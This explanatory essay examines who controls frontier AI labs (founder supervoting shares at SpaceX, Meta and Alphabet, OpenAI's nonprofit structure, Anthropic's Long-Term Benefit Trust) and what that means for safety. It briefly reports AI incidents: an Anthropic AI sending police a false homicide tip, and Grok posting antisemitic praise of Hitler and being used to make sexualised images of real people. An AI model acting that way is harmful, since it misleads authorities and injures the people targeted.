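# Who controls frontier AI research, and what that does to safety

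## What it means to control AI research

Control over AI research is the power to decide what the leading AI companies work on, which of the resulting systems reach the public, and how cautiously those systems are built. In late 2026, a few founders, boards, suppliers and governments hold most of that power, through shareholder votes, the right to appoint directors, money, computer chips, or state authority. People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether this concentration increases or reduces the danger.

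A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier models. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Capability research makes models able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. The two can overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can serve both purposes.

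### The companies and states involved

Five American companies matter most in frontier AI research. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, the Google division led by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own models. The fifth is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which acquired his AI lab xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Unusually, SpaceX also rents compute to two of its competitors, Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026). Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and holds more than 82% of the votes, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

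The leading Chinese labs include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Leading AI companies*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. The gap in ability between Chinese and American labs looks smaller than the gap in revenue. Z.ai publishes its model GLM-5.3 with open weights, so anyone with enough compute can run and alter it. On Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 performs as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

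AI labs depend on a few large suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Counting the labs can understate how much a supplier matters. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud company or chip maker, so customers see more variety than the underlying infrastructure has.

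The states that matter most are the United States and China, which host the labs, and Taiwan, which hosts TSMC. The European Union acts mainly through law, especially its AI Act.

### From universities to companies

Universities are missing from that list, though they would have been prominent on it as recently as 2010. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

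The latest full-year count uses a different measure. Stanford HAI used Epoch AI's list of notable models and counted 95 for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities alone produced one, and joint company-university teams produced five. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

Epoch AI picks these models by hand. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, collecting many citations, having over a million monthly users, or costing over a million dollars to train. The last two criteria favour companies almost by definition, so the count is a poor guide to how much good AI research universities do, though a much better one to who builds the big systems.

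Money explains a good part of the change. Chesterman and Loy (2026) report in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that in 2021 the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. Companies also have far more data, they write, and have drawn researchers away from universities. They acknowledge that important science has been done outside universities before, for example at AT&T's Bell Labs. But they think AI is different because the technology will spread so widely through society while the incentives behind the research increasingly follow profit.

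A university group without industrial amounts of compute can still study small models or more efficient methods, but Marciniak notes that it may be unable to reproduce or challenge a lab's claims about a frontier model. The move to companies therefore changed both who does the research and who can check it.

### Control, ownership, influence and responsibility

Someone controls a decision if they can make it happen, or block it, against the wishes of others. Control is often confused with ownership, influence and responsibility. Ownership is a claim on a company's profits. Influence is having a say in a decision without being able to veto it. Responsibility is the duty to answer for what happened, and people can be responsible for an outcome they had little power over.

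Different parties can hold the largest ownership stake in a lab, most of its votes, and control over its compute. In an invented example, a pension fund is the largest owner of a lab named Halden, with 40% of the shares, but its shares carry no votes. Halden's founder owns 6%, and those shares carry most of the votes. Halden rents all its compute from a cloud company that owns no part of the lab, under a contract that lets the cloud company refuse to host any model it considers dangerous.

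Halden trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. An outside tester warns that criminals could use it to break into hospital computer systems. The pension fund asks the founder to wait, but the founder refuses and sets a release date. Then the cloud company declines to host the model. No other supplier has room, so the release does not happen.

The pension fund stood to receive the largest share of the profit, but it could only make requests. The tester had influence. The cloud company had no shares and no board seat, but it had blocking control. It could keep the model off its machines, though it could not make Halden repair the model or hire safety researchers. If the release had gone ahead and a hospital had shut down, the public would have looked first to the founder for an answer.

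Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, so their lack of votes doesn't show how much control they have.

The SpaceX lease comes closer to Halden's hosting contract. After SpaceX agreed to rent a data centre to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote that it "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, found no such clause in the press release and could not establish whether the contract had one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the filed terms let either side end the deal on 90 days' notice. Under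 amended terms, the earliest date for giving notice is in January 2027, according to the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. This right would let SpaceX take back the chips after some months, but it is poorly suited to stopping a particular model at short notice.

Some writers define "control" more strictly, so that it includes responsibility. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, reserve the word for identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and who must answer for failing to do so. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) likewise looks for whoever holds the decisive right to authorize, delay or deny an action and must later justify the choice. Under the first definition, Halden's founder might not have control if the founder would face no consequences after a disaster. The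 definition without this requirement is more practical here because it leaves open whether the people with power over AI ever have to answer for using it.

### Three decisions

Control is always control over something, and three decisions matter most for safety.

The first decision is what to research. A lab can assign its scientists to build a model that writes software unaided, build one that helps design drugs, or find ways to detect when a model deceives its users. A question that no lab wants to pay for may go unanswered, since few others can afford to study frontier models.

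The next decision is whether to keep a finished model inside the company, offer it to selected customers, put it on general sale, or release its weights openly. Releasing the weights is practically irreversible, because nobody can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

The remaining decision is how much speed or revenue to give up for safety. A lab can spend an extra month on testing, turn down a contract, or give safety research more of its compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is an economic model of competing labs in which each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so more for safety leaves less for the other two. Labs often make this decision as part of another one, as when they delay a release to finish a test.

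The same actor can have a lot of power over one of these decisions and little over another. Halden's cloud company, for example, could veto a release but had no say in what the scientists studied.

### The claim that concentration harms safety

The case against concentrated control holds that it lowers the priority of safety. It rests on four premises.

1. Few people and bodies can make these decisions. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, liken the power of the American AI companies to that of the robber barons, the industrial magnates of the late nineteenth century. Amodei, who holds some of this power, professes to be "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration that came about "almost overnight, almost by accident", in remarks that Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported.

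2. These people gain from speed, while much of the possible harm falls on others. Gan uses the term hazard externality for the part of the danger that a lab's speed creates and the lab does not count, because others bear it. In a model with three equal labs, each counts only a third of the danger it adds. Even that understates the premise, since Gan's sum covers only what the labs themselves stand to lose and leaves out everyone else.

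3. Existing checks do not reliably stop them. At most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything, in the judgement of Rosenbacke and colleagues. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It is voluntary, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The government has not given up all authority, however. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, a White House task force declared that reporting and repairing such incidents "is not optional", as VandeHei and Allen recount.

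4. Broader control would choose more safety. "Broader" could mean votes for ordinary shareholders, a veto for employees, or a say for the public through its government. In each case the newcomers would have to want more caution than the present holders of power do, and be willing to pay for it in slower progress or lower returns.

The last premise does not follow from the others. Someone could accept that a handful of people run AI, that they gain from haste and that nobody can stop them, and still expect shareholders or voters to push for more haste. Gan's model has no bearing on this premise because it leaves out the wider public. Its cautious alternative is a common rule that maximises the labs' own joint payoff.

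### The rival claim

Defenders of concentrated control argue that it can protect safety from market pressure, partly because a founder whom investors cannot outvote is free to delay a profitable product or pay for research that earns nothing for years. Anthropic is the usual example. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Anthropic says the trust helps it achieve its public benefit mission. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, grants that such an arrangement could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves judgements about safety and access to a very small group.

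Another argument is that the company that builds a model should hold unusually strong power over who gets it, because that company sees the model's dangers before anyone else does. *Final Authority in AI Governance* calls this position frontier-provider sovereignty and treats it as coherent, at least on a charitable reading.

Another part of the defence is that fewer labs should mean less racing, if labs cut corners because they fear losing to one another. Gan finds that each lab races harder as more labs join, assuming that adding labs does not by itself change the total danger at a given level of research effort.

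"Concentration" can mean that few people control a lab or that an industry has few labs, and a remedy for one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Splitting one lab into three would spread control and add two competitors, while giving the lab's employees a veto over its releases would spread control without adding any.

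## Founders who cannot be outvoted

An ordinary share carries one vote, so if a founder raises money by selling too many shares, the buyers can outvote the founder. Dual-class companies reduce this risk by selling Class A shares, with one vote each, to the public, while the founder and other insiders keep Class B shares, which usually carry ten votes each. Both classes typically have the same claim on profits.

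When Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares carry one, a founder who holds all the Class B shares needs only a little over one-eleventh of the stock, about 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. Class B shares generally convert to Class A when sold, so the extra votes stay with the insiders who keep their shares longest.

The Nasdaq stock exchange calls a company a "controlled company" if one person or group holds more than half the votes for electing directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, meaning directors without disqualifying ties to it. It also doesn't need fully independent committees to pick board candidates and set executives' pay. It still needs an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

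### How the votes add up at SpaceX

SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. The share counts below are as of 1 May, before the sale, and come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| | Class A shares (1 vote) | Class B shares (10 votes) | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 849,494,440 | 5,569,053,075 | 56,540,025,190 |
| All holders | 6,932,508,000 | 5,952,790,410 | 66,460,412,100 |

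Dividing the first total by the second gives Musk 85.1% of the votes. Both Class B counts include 350 million shares that Musk could obtain by exercising options.

SpaceX planned to sell 555,555,555 new Class A shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion. Adding those shares' votes to the total lowers Musk's voting power to 84.4%, a drop of less than one percentage point. SpaceX also gave a post-sale figure of 82.4%, which leaves out the options and uses slightly older share counts. The company later bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. According to The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026), that deal also reduces Musk's voting power by less than a point.

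Roughly a fifth of all the votes come from shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned. Most of these shares become fully his only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and founds a Mars colony of at least a million people.

Only a majority of Class B votes can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds more than 90% of them. Wang and Binnie noted for Reuters that the board typically keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even at companies with dual-class shares. Class B holders also elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, or five of the eight.

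These rights last as long as any Class B shares exist, so Musk could stay in charge with far less stock. By the May counts, other people held about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could sell shares until he held only slightly more than that, about 3% of the company, and still choose most of the board and be safe from dismissal.

Shareholders who cannot win a vote have few other options. To sue SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf, an investor needs 3% of the shares, worth about $45 billion at the expected valuation (Tully, 2026, *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*). To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, an investor must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so the investor must solicit Musk too.

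### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, holds 61% of the company's votes with roughly 13% of its shares, according to a shareholder proposal on *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the investors' network PRI. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2,196,045,588 Class A and 342,377,716 Class B shares in April 2026, which comes to about 5.62 billion votes because each Class B share carries ten. Zuckerberg has 3,418,879,127 of those votes, or about 61%, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's tally of the 2026 shareholder meeting.

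Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can outvote all other shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet, if they vote together. In April 2026 Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3% (Alphabet, 2026). Either could be outvoted if the other sided with all the remaining shareholders.

| Founder | Company | Votes | Voting stock owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | SpaceX | 84.4% | 47.8% |
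| Zuckerberg | Meta | 61% | 13% |
| Page | Alphabet | 27.4% | 5.8% |
| Brin | Alphabet | 25.3% | 5.4% |

The figures for Musk apply after the share sale and include his options. Those for Page and Brin exclude Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares.

Independent directors are a weaker check than their name suggests. Eleven of the twelve candidates in Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) counted as independent, and SpaceX classed five of its eight directors as independent. But independence concerns a director's ties to the company, and a founder with a majority of the votes can still vote out any independent director.

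### The 2017 dispute over OpenAI

OpenAI's founders could not agree on how much control one of them should have. They had set up the lab as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared that Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, would build and control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. By mid-2017 they believed they needed far more money than donors would give, so they began to discuss a for-profit company. Emails made public during Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show how the talks broke down.

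In August Shivon Zilis, who was carrying messages between the two sides, wrote to Musk that co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever insisted that no single person have absolute control of AGI and that power be spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk wrote in September that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed a board that would grow to 12 people, or perhaps 16.

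On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman replied that this structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want that, but they answered that the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him, and that he might decide to keep it once AGI was close. In the same email they told Sam Altman they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk wrote back that he had had enough. He said they could start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

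Musk had a reasonable case for control. He was a major donor, and without his money the lab might have fallen behind DeepMind, which they all feared. But whether he kept his promise to give up control would have been up to him. The emails were also part of a negotiation, and Brockman and Sutskever stood to gain power if Musk had less, so their warnings were partly self-interested.

Musk's control of SpaceX, and through it xAI, is more durable than the control he asked for in 2017. He said then that "this will change quickly", and the SpaceX charter contains no similar provision.

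### Does a founder's majority protect safety?

Defenders say that a founder with a majority of votes can refuse investors who want quick returns. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) make the general case for founder control in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, on business rather than safety grounds. They argue that the greater danger is a company with scattered, powerless shareholders and a hired manager who owns no stock and answers to nobody, and that a founder with most of the votes prevents this. Critics reply that a founder who sells shares while keeping the votes bears less and less of the loss from bad decisions.

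A founder's control can protect safety only if shareholders want more speed than the founder does. Votes at Meta's 2026 meeting offer some evidence of what shareholders want. One proposal called for oversight of how Meta uses data for AI, and another concerned data protection and AI chatbots. They won 10.2% and 6.6% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*, but Zuckerberg's own votes depress those numbers. If he voted all his shares against both, and turnout was just over 92%, as Barchart (2026) reported, then roughly 30% of the other votes favoured the first proposal and 20% the second, so both would have failed without him. A proposal to end the dual-class structure also failed, with 26.5%, but the same calculation puts support among other shareholders at around 80%. On these estimates, most of the other shareholders wanted more power over Meta but did not support the two AI proposals.

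That result is evidence against the idea that ordinary shareholders would choose more caution. It is weaker evidence that they would demand speed, since neither proposal asked Meta to delay a model. Boardroom Alpha (2026) lists three AI proposals that Alphabet shareholders put forward in 2026, including one on how the board oversees AI. All three failed, and Page and Brin could have defeated them however everyone else voted.

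Shareholders sometimes want less spending on AI. In October 2025 Meta's shares fell 11% in a day after it raised its spending plans, though a large one-off tax charge announced at the same time may explain part of the fall. Zuckerberg could continue anyway, because a founder with a majority of the votes can resist shareholder pressure to slow down as well as pressure to hurry.

The argument also assumes that market pressure works mainly through votes. A founder who cannot be outvoted can still run out of money or lose customers to a faster competitor. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.69 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). It expected about $74 billion from its share sale and planned to spend part of it on compute for AI. Investors gave that money without getting any real say, which supports the defenders' case,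 but a founder who needs more later must still persuade someone to provide it.

Most of all, the argument depends on the founder wanting caution, because dual-class shares protect the founder's priorities, whatever they are.

### What Musk and Zuckerberg have done with it

Musk has warned about dangerous AI longer than almost any other lab head. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. According to SpaceX, he became chief executive of xAI the same month.

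xAI's safety record does not match those warnings. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Within days of the posts, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs usually report their safety tests. It published one in August. In January 2026 regulators in several countries opened investigations after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI first restricted the image tool to paying customers and then tightened its limits on editing pictures of real people. In its share prospectus SpaceX warned investors that it "could continue to be subjected to claims and investigations" over Grok's output.

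It's harder to say how much of this Musk decided himself. xAI attributed the July posts to a faulty update, not to an order from him. The Grok 4 release is easier to trace to him, because he presented the launch and, as chief executive, could have delayed it until the card was ready. His clearest personal decisions were to merge xAI with X in 2025 and then with SpaceX in February 2026, since he controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. The second merger gave the young lab access to a much larger company's money.

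Zuckerberg has been more open about wanting to move fast. In June 2025, after a disappointing release of Meta's Llama 4 models, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers for it. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, its older laboratory for exploratory research. FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, announced the next month that he was leaving.

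The new group released its first model in 2026. In a results statement from Meta (2026), Zuckerberg called the company "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". Barchart reported that at the shareholder meeting he described four opportunities in AI: better apps and advertising, personal agents, business agents and AI hardware. All four are commercial, as is normal for a meeting with investors. Although the list doesn't reveal how much Meta spends on safety, it does show what kind of research the new group exists to support, and no other shareholder had the votes to choose differently.

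The records of Musk and Zuckerberg suggest that a founder's stated fear of AI is a poor guide to what the founder's lab will do. Musk's warnings were much stronger than Zuckerberg's, yet xAI released a leading model before publishing its safety report. Two cases are too few to show that the founders' voting majorities caused their labs' behavior, especially since labs without a dominant founder have also rushed releases. Anthropic's co-founders, who hold just over half the company's general votes, profess more cautious aims, and their votes would protect those aims in the same way.

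Priorities can also change while voting control stays in place. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) quotes governance experts at Harvard Law School asking whether Musk, then 54, would still be the best leader for SpaceX at 84. They were worried about the business, but a founder's judgement about safety could decline too. SpaceX's charter also lets Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to family members and certain trusts, so control of xAI could one day go to heirs whose views on AI are unknown.

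## Nonprofits, trusts and companies with a public purpose

A founder with most of the votes can keep a lab cautious only for as long as the founder wants to. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each looked for a legal structure that would hold the lab to a public mission even if its leaders or investors lost interest. How well such a structure works depends on who can sue or dismiss the people in charge, and on whether those who hold that power can use it when a lot of money is at stake.

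### Four legal forms

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a company, and its directors can dismiss the company's directors. The charity has no shareholders. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and normally only their fellow directors can dismiss them. If they neglect the charity's purpose, the state attorney general can sue them, but members of the public can't, and donors usually can't either.

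A capped-profit company limits investors' earnings to a fixed multiple of what they put in and passes the rest to a nonprofit. No statute defines this form, and OpenAI created it by writing the cap into its contracts with investors. The cap gives nobody a new right to sue over the mission or dismiss anyone, so the nonprofit's board and the attorney general are still responsible for enforcing the mission.

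A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Shareholders elect and remove the directors unless the charter gives someone else that right. Under the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests. To sue, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

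Investors need $2 million of stock to sue Anthropic's directors, or about 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That is a far lower threshold than SpaceX sets. Winning is much harder, because Delaware law protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that being a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to the public.

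A purpose trust holds property for a purpose instead of for particular people. Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries who can sue a careless trustee, so the document that creates it must name someone else to enforce it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a description by the trust's lawyers, according to which Anthropic itself and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust. The trustees are supposed to check the company, and they can dismiss the directors they elect. If the trustees neglect the mission, the company can sue them but the public cannot.

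### OpenAI's path from charity to company

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but donors gave only about $130 million over the following years. In March 2019, a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

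OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on its directors. But investors still had leverage, because OpenAI kept needing more money. Those who supplied $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary company within two years.

That December OpenAI proposed converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have owned shares and spent the proceeds on charitable work. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the nonprofit, could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The conversion took effect in October 2025.

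The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, a right that doesn't depend on the size of its stake. But the conversion removed the caps on investors' profits, and the Foundation lost its claim to everything above them. If OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, most of the gain will now go to investors and employees.

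The Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors is also weaker than it looks, because many of the Foundation's own directors, including Altman, sit on both boards. If the company's board neglected the mission, they would have to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms protect the mission better than the earlier proposal did, but that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

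Two people are meant to be less exposed to that temptation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Kolter's committee has the strongest formal safety power at OpenAI. Under the California agreement, it can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman or someone he designates ordinarily makes the release decision, so the committee would have to overrule management to use this power. Delaware's attorney general added a condition that bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits when they decide safety and security questions. On paper, this is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors,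 who must balance profit against the mission.

It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already used its greatest power once, on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Its formal control was about as complete as company law allows, since no investor had a vote and Altman had no shares with which to outvote anyone.

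OpenAI's board could not make its dismissal of Altman last. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept. The directors could have kept Altman out, but the lab would have had hardly any researchers left. After four days they agreed to his return, and most of those who had dismissed him left the board.

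The board won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board until the following March, and the new directors commissioned an outside review. But the board had weakened its position by giving staff, investors and the public almost no explanation for firing Altman, so nobody outside the boardroom could judge whether it had a good case.

The reasons for Altman's removal remain disputed. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the decision, found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision.

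In a 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

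These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board can lose trust in a chief executive without disagreeing about any particular model, and the loss still matters for safety because directors rely on the chief executive to tell them what the company has tested and found. The events of November 2023 show much more clearly that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if his staff and financial backers will leave with him than that the board chose safety and investors chose profit.

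### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He sued in California in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He argued that Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business for their own gain, and that Microsoft had helped them. OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and was now trying to hold back a competitor of his own lab, xAI.

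Musk lost the May 2026 verdict because he brought his claims too late. The legal time limit for bringing a claim generally starts when the person suing learns of the harm or should have learned of it. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in 2019, five years before Musk sued.

The verdict was based on timing, so it did not settle whether the founders had made Musk a binding promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, or whether they had broken one. It also did not establish that the 2019 or 2025 structure was faithful to the charity's purpose. The agreements with the two attorneys general still apply, because neither official was a party to Musk's case.

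The case also showed that a donor's lawsuit is a poor way to protect a mission. OpenAI changed its structure step by step, and at each step an outsider could reasonably wait and see. By the time the change looked serious enough to fight over, it was too late to sue. Few donors without Musk's wealth and competing business could have paid for such a case or would have been willing to.

### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

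Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, made their lab a public benefit corporation and gave power over its board to a separate trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, calls the result a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". The structure includes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
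|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
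| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

Classes F and T each consist of a single share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that selling more stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Ordinary dual-class shares would give the founders less protection.

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together these holdings make up roughly a tenth of the company, which puts the founders' actual share of the vote above 50.1%. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under irrevocable agreements, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

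Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company, and doing so would not reduce the votes of the Class F share. A founder who has given away most of a fortune has less incentive to rush out a product, but also less to lose if the company is badly run.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The remaining trustees fill any vacancy by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

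### If the founders, the trust and the shareholders disagree

In the simplest case, an ordinary shareholder resolution, the founders win if they agree, because they have 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg explains that if most of them cannot agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. Public investors might then decide the result, although the founders' own Class A shares count in that split.

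The trust has the advantage on the board, where its four directors can outvote the other three. A board majority can normally dismiss the chief executive. The founders' votes can't remove the trust's four directors, but the trustees can't give those directors orders. Popular AI points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it could do so only by choosing directors willing to stop them.

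The trust's directors can lose their majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three trust directors and three others, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive, Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie. For about five months, therefore, the trust's directors could not outvote the other three on their own, except perhaps on a question where Amodei had a conflict of interest.

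Under Delaware law, selling Anthropic or rewriting its charter would generally require approval from both the board and shareholders. The trust's directors could block either change in the board vote, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. Public investors could not get either change approved without the agreement of both groups.

Changing the trust itself is more complicated. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the original rules let a large enough majority of shareholders amend it without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe against the trustees. The required majority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Critics thought the rules let investors remove the trust's power just when it was inconvenient to them. The trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026, and loops could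 only infer that it must contain a way to dissolve the trust, since the charter had none. Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus later that month.

After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a say through their Class E shares, which Rijo reports they lose if they join a competitor. If Mowshowitz is right, the managers the trust oversees can override it together with the staff who work for them. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties must agree. Still, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive within days in 2023, so it is easy to imagine founders and employees uniting against an outside body.

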